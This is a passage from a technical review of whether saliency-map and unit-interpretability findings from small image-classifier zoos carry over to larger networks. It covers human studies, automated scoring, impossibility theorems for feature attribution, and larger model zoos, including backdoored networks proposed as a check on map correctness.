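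The researchers tested this on nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For each of 84 randomly chosen units per network, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

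When the example images were real photographs, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between the networks were not significant. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 400 million images was no easier to understand than one trained on about a million.

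Even 80 percent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs in the main experiment were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, performance dropped sharply. Performance fell almost to chance when the example images were artificial ones that a computer had optimized to activate the unit.

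Nine networks are a small sample, and testing more with human participants is expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of example images $E$. The program calculates how much more the photograph resembles the strongly activating examples $E^+$ than the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

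$$d(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and $q^-$ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-c\,[d(q^+) - d(q^-)]\big)},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant fitted to a small share of the human results. The score of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results across units. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because the human results are noisy, with about 30 participants per unit. The program also predicted results for units that nobody had yet tested, and participants did much better on the units it rated easiest than on those it rated hardest.

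With this program, the researchers could compare 835 networks and more than 70 million units. GoogLeNet again scored highest. Across networks, the average score fell as accuracy on ImageNet rose, with a correlation between about −0.5 and −0.6. The score concerns how easily a person can recognize what activates a unit, which doesn't determine whether a saliency map changes with the prediction. The trend therefore doesn't directly support the claim by Karimi and colleagues that saliency maps follow predictions less closely in better networks.

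The 835 networks also differ in architecture, width and training data, so something other than accuracy may make their units harder to understand. The result is still a reason not to assume that a method that fails on small networks will work on large ones just because they are larger.

### A proof that does not depend on a sample

Testing an explanation method on some networks, however many, doesn't establish how it behaves on others. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved results about whole classes of models. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's class score for the image and its class score for a baseline image. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores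 for each. They showed that, if the class of models is rich enough, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how completeness can cause this. Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness 1, the baseline brightness is 0, and two networks compute the class scores

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2x - 4\max(0,\ x - 0.75).$$

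Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so a complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises $f$ and lowers $g$, because $g$ peaks at a brightness of 0.75 and then falls. If both networks are equally likely, the pixel's score doesn't help predict the effect of brightening it. The plain gradient, which is not complete, is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, so its sign correctly predicts the effect in each network.

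Two ReLU units are enough to compute $g$ for any brightness of 0 or more. A wider network can also compute it by setting the weights of its other units to zero, so adding parameters does not remove the problem. The problem depends on the model being able to change slope as $g$ does. A purely linear model cannot, and its Integrated Gradients scores do reveal the effect of a small change when the brightness differs from the baseline.

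This kind of proof applies directly to larger networks, while results from the Small CNN Zoo need further evidence to apply to them. But proving that a method can fail doesn't tell us how often it fails on networks that people train. We need a population of trained networks to find out whether networks like $g$ are common or almost nonexistent after training on photographs.

### Zoos of larger networks

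Larger populations now exist. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues object that the size and simplicity of most earlier zoos "are far from the models people actually deploy". They also criticize Schürholt and colleagues' zoo of ResNet18 networks because its networks differ only in their random seed, so predicting a network's properties means predicting the effects of chance. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a more varied population, but according to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, only a small fraction of its networks is public. They therefore trained four new zoos and plan to release them all.

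| Zoo | Networks | Parameters | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1,600 | 11.2 million | Learning rate, weight decay, seed |
| Backdoored ResNet18 | 600 | 11.2 million | As above, plus the trigger and the target class |
| Vision transformers of one size | 728 | 21.7 million | Pretrained weights, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, batch size, seed |
| Vision transformers of many sizes | 1,015 | 2.0 to 85.9 million | As above, plus width and depth |

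Weight decay has a similar purpose to the L2 penalty in the Small CNN Zoo. The largest networks here have about 17,000 times as many parameters as the networks in that zoo.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used the zoos to predict accuracy and robustness, detect backdoors and repair pruned networks. None of these tasks tests an explanation method. The main applications in Han and colleagues' survey, which include retrieving models and searching for architectures, don't include such tests either. The accuracy predictions by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also don't repeat the 2020 transfer test. Their best predictors for the ResNet18 zoo reached a τ of about 0.90, but had learned from other ResNet18 networks.

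The design of these zoos would still suit tests of saliency maps. For the ResNet18 zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues drew the learning rate and weight decay independently at random, so researchers could estimate how each affects the maps, as Karimi and colleagues did. They could not compare optimizers, because all 1,600 networks use SGD.

The 728 vision transformers would fill that gap. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained every combination of pretrained weights, settings and seed once with SGD and once with AdamW, a variant of Adam. This gives 364 pairs of networks that differ only in the optimizer, a matched comparison that the Small CNN Zoo mostly lacks. The zoo with many sizes is less suitable because it uses different learning rates for the two optimizers, so a difference between the maps could come from the optimizer or the learning rate.

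All the vision transformers started from pretrained weights and then trained further on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes. This is common practice, but it means a comparison would show only how the settings of this extra training affect the maps. Networks with the same starting point also have less room to diverge, so maps that looked stable here might vary much more between networks trained from scratch.

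The backdoored networks are the most promising for checking whether maps are correct. Each has a clean twin with the same hyperparameters and seed, and only the training images differ. For two of the three attacks, the trigger is a 3×3-pixel patch, so a map for the attacker's chosen class should highlight that patch in the backdoored network but not in its twin. The third attack slightly warps the whole image, so there is no small region to check.

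Researchers could also use networks that others have published. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) downloaded 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face to train a program that represents and generates network weights. The largest model has about 1.3 billion parameters. They conclude that "curated model zoos are not indispensable" for this purpose.

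Curated zoos are still more useful than published models for testing the effects of training choices. Many models on Hugging Face have little documentation, and Falk and colleagues found no information about the training data for about half of the models in their collection. If nobody recorded the optimizer, researchers can't estimate its effect. Even where records exist, the training choices weren't randomly assigned. Published models are more useful for finding out how often a method fails on the networks people share.

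### What each kind of claim needs

Whether a finding from small networks extends to larger ones depends heavily on what kind of finding it is. Counterexamples are the easiest to extend. One small network with a wrong map is enough to refute the claim that a method gives correct maps for every convolutional network. The failure can also be copied into a wider network of the same design by setting the weights of the extra filters to zero.

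A defender of the method can reply that it works on large networks after ordinary training. To answer that, researchers have to show that such training produces the same kind of failure, as Kim and colleagues did for complex rules in two larger architectures.

A ranking of methods carries over to a larger network only if every method keeps its place. The four methods that Karimi and colleagues tested can be ordered in 24 ways, so even if the ranking in a larger network had nothing to do with the ranking in the zoo, the two would match by chance one time in 24. A match in a single larger architecture would therefore be only moderate evidence. The zoo with many sizes of vision transformer has 68 architectures, but they all share the same basic design, so they would not count as 68 independent tests. A better test would include convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, and calculate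 τ between their rankings.

Researchers would also need to settle how they process the maps and which version of Grad-CAM they use for transformers. Otherwise, a change in the ranking might come from these choices rather than the networks.

A failure rate is the hardest number to carry over because it describes a particular population. Suppose a method gives a wrong map for 20 percent of the networks in the Small CNN Zoo. That figure depends on how many of the networks have high dropout rates or never learned the task, which follows from the ranges Unterthiner and colleagues chose for the settings. With other ranges, the same method could fail on 5 or 50 percent.

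To estimate the failure rate for larger networks, researchers need a large random sample of the networks they care about and a definition of failure that they can check. If they find no failures in 300 randomly chosen networks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because at that rate a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. A sample from Hugging Face would reflect what people publish, but most of the networks there have no known correct map. Researchers could check the maps by covering patches of the image, but that check is imperfect.

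A trend with accuracy can even reverse outside the range that researchers measured. In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues scored how easy the units of a ResNet-50 were to understand after each of 100 training epochs. The average score rose steeply during the first epoch, to about 0.93, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. If they had stopped after the first epoch, they would have concluded that more accurate networks are easier to understand. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to recognize.

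The Small CNN Zoo has a similar limitation. Its best CIFAR-10 networks reach about 56 percent accuracy, while the best ResNets in the 2020 transfer test reach 93 percent, so trends in the zoo only cover accuracies well below those that matter to most users. Karimi and colleagues claim that the gap grows in better networks. Extending that claim to the higher accuracies requires measuring the gap there, with a method that doesn't depend on how often the networks disagree.

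Kalogeropoulos and colleagues saved each network in the ResNet18 zoo every five epochs, so researchers could follow the same network as its accuracy rises instead of comparing networks with different settings. Computing a gradient map for each of the ten classes on each of 100 images would take 1.6 million backward passes for one checkpoint per network, or 16 million for all ten. If the maps for different classes became more alike as the networks improved, the claim would hold for networks over 2,000 times as large as those in the original study.
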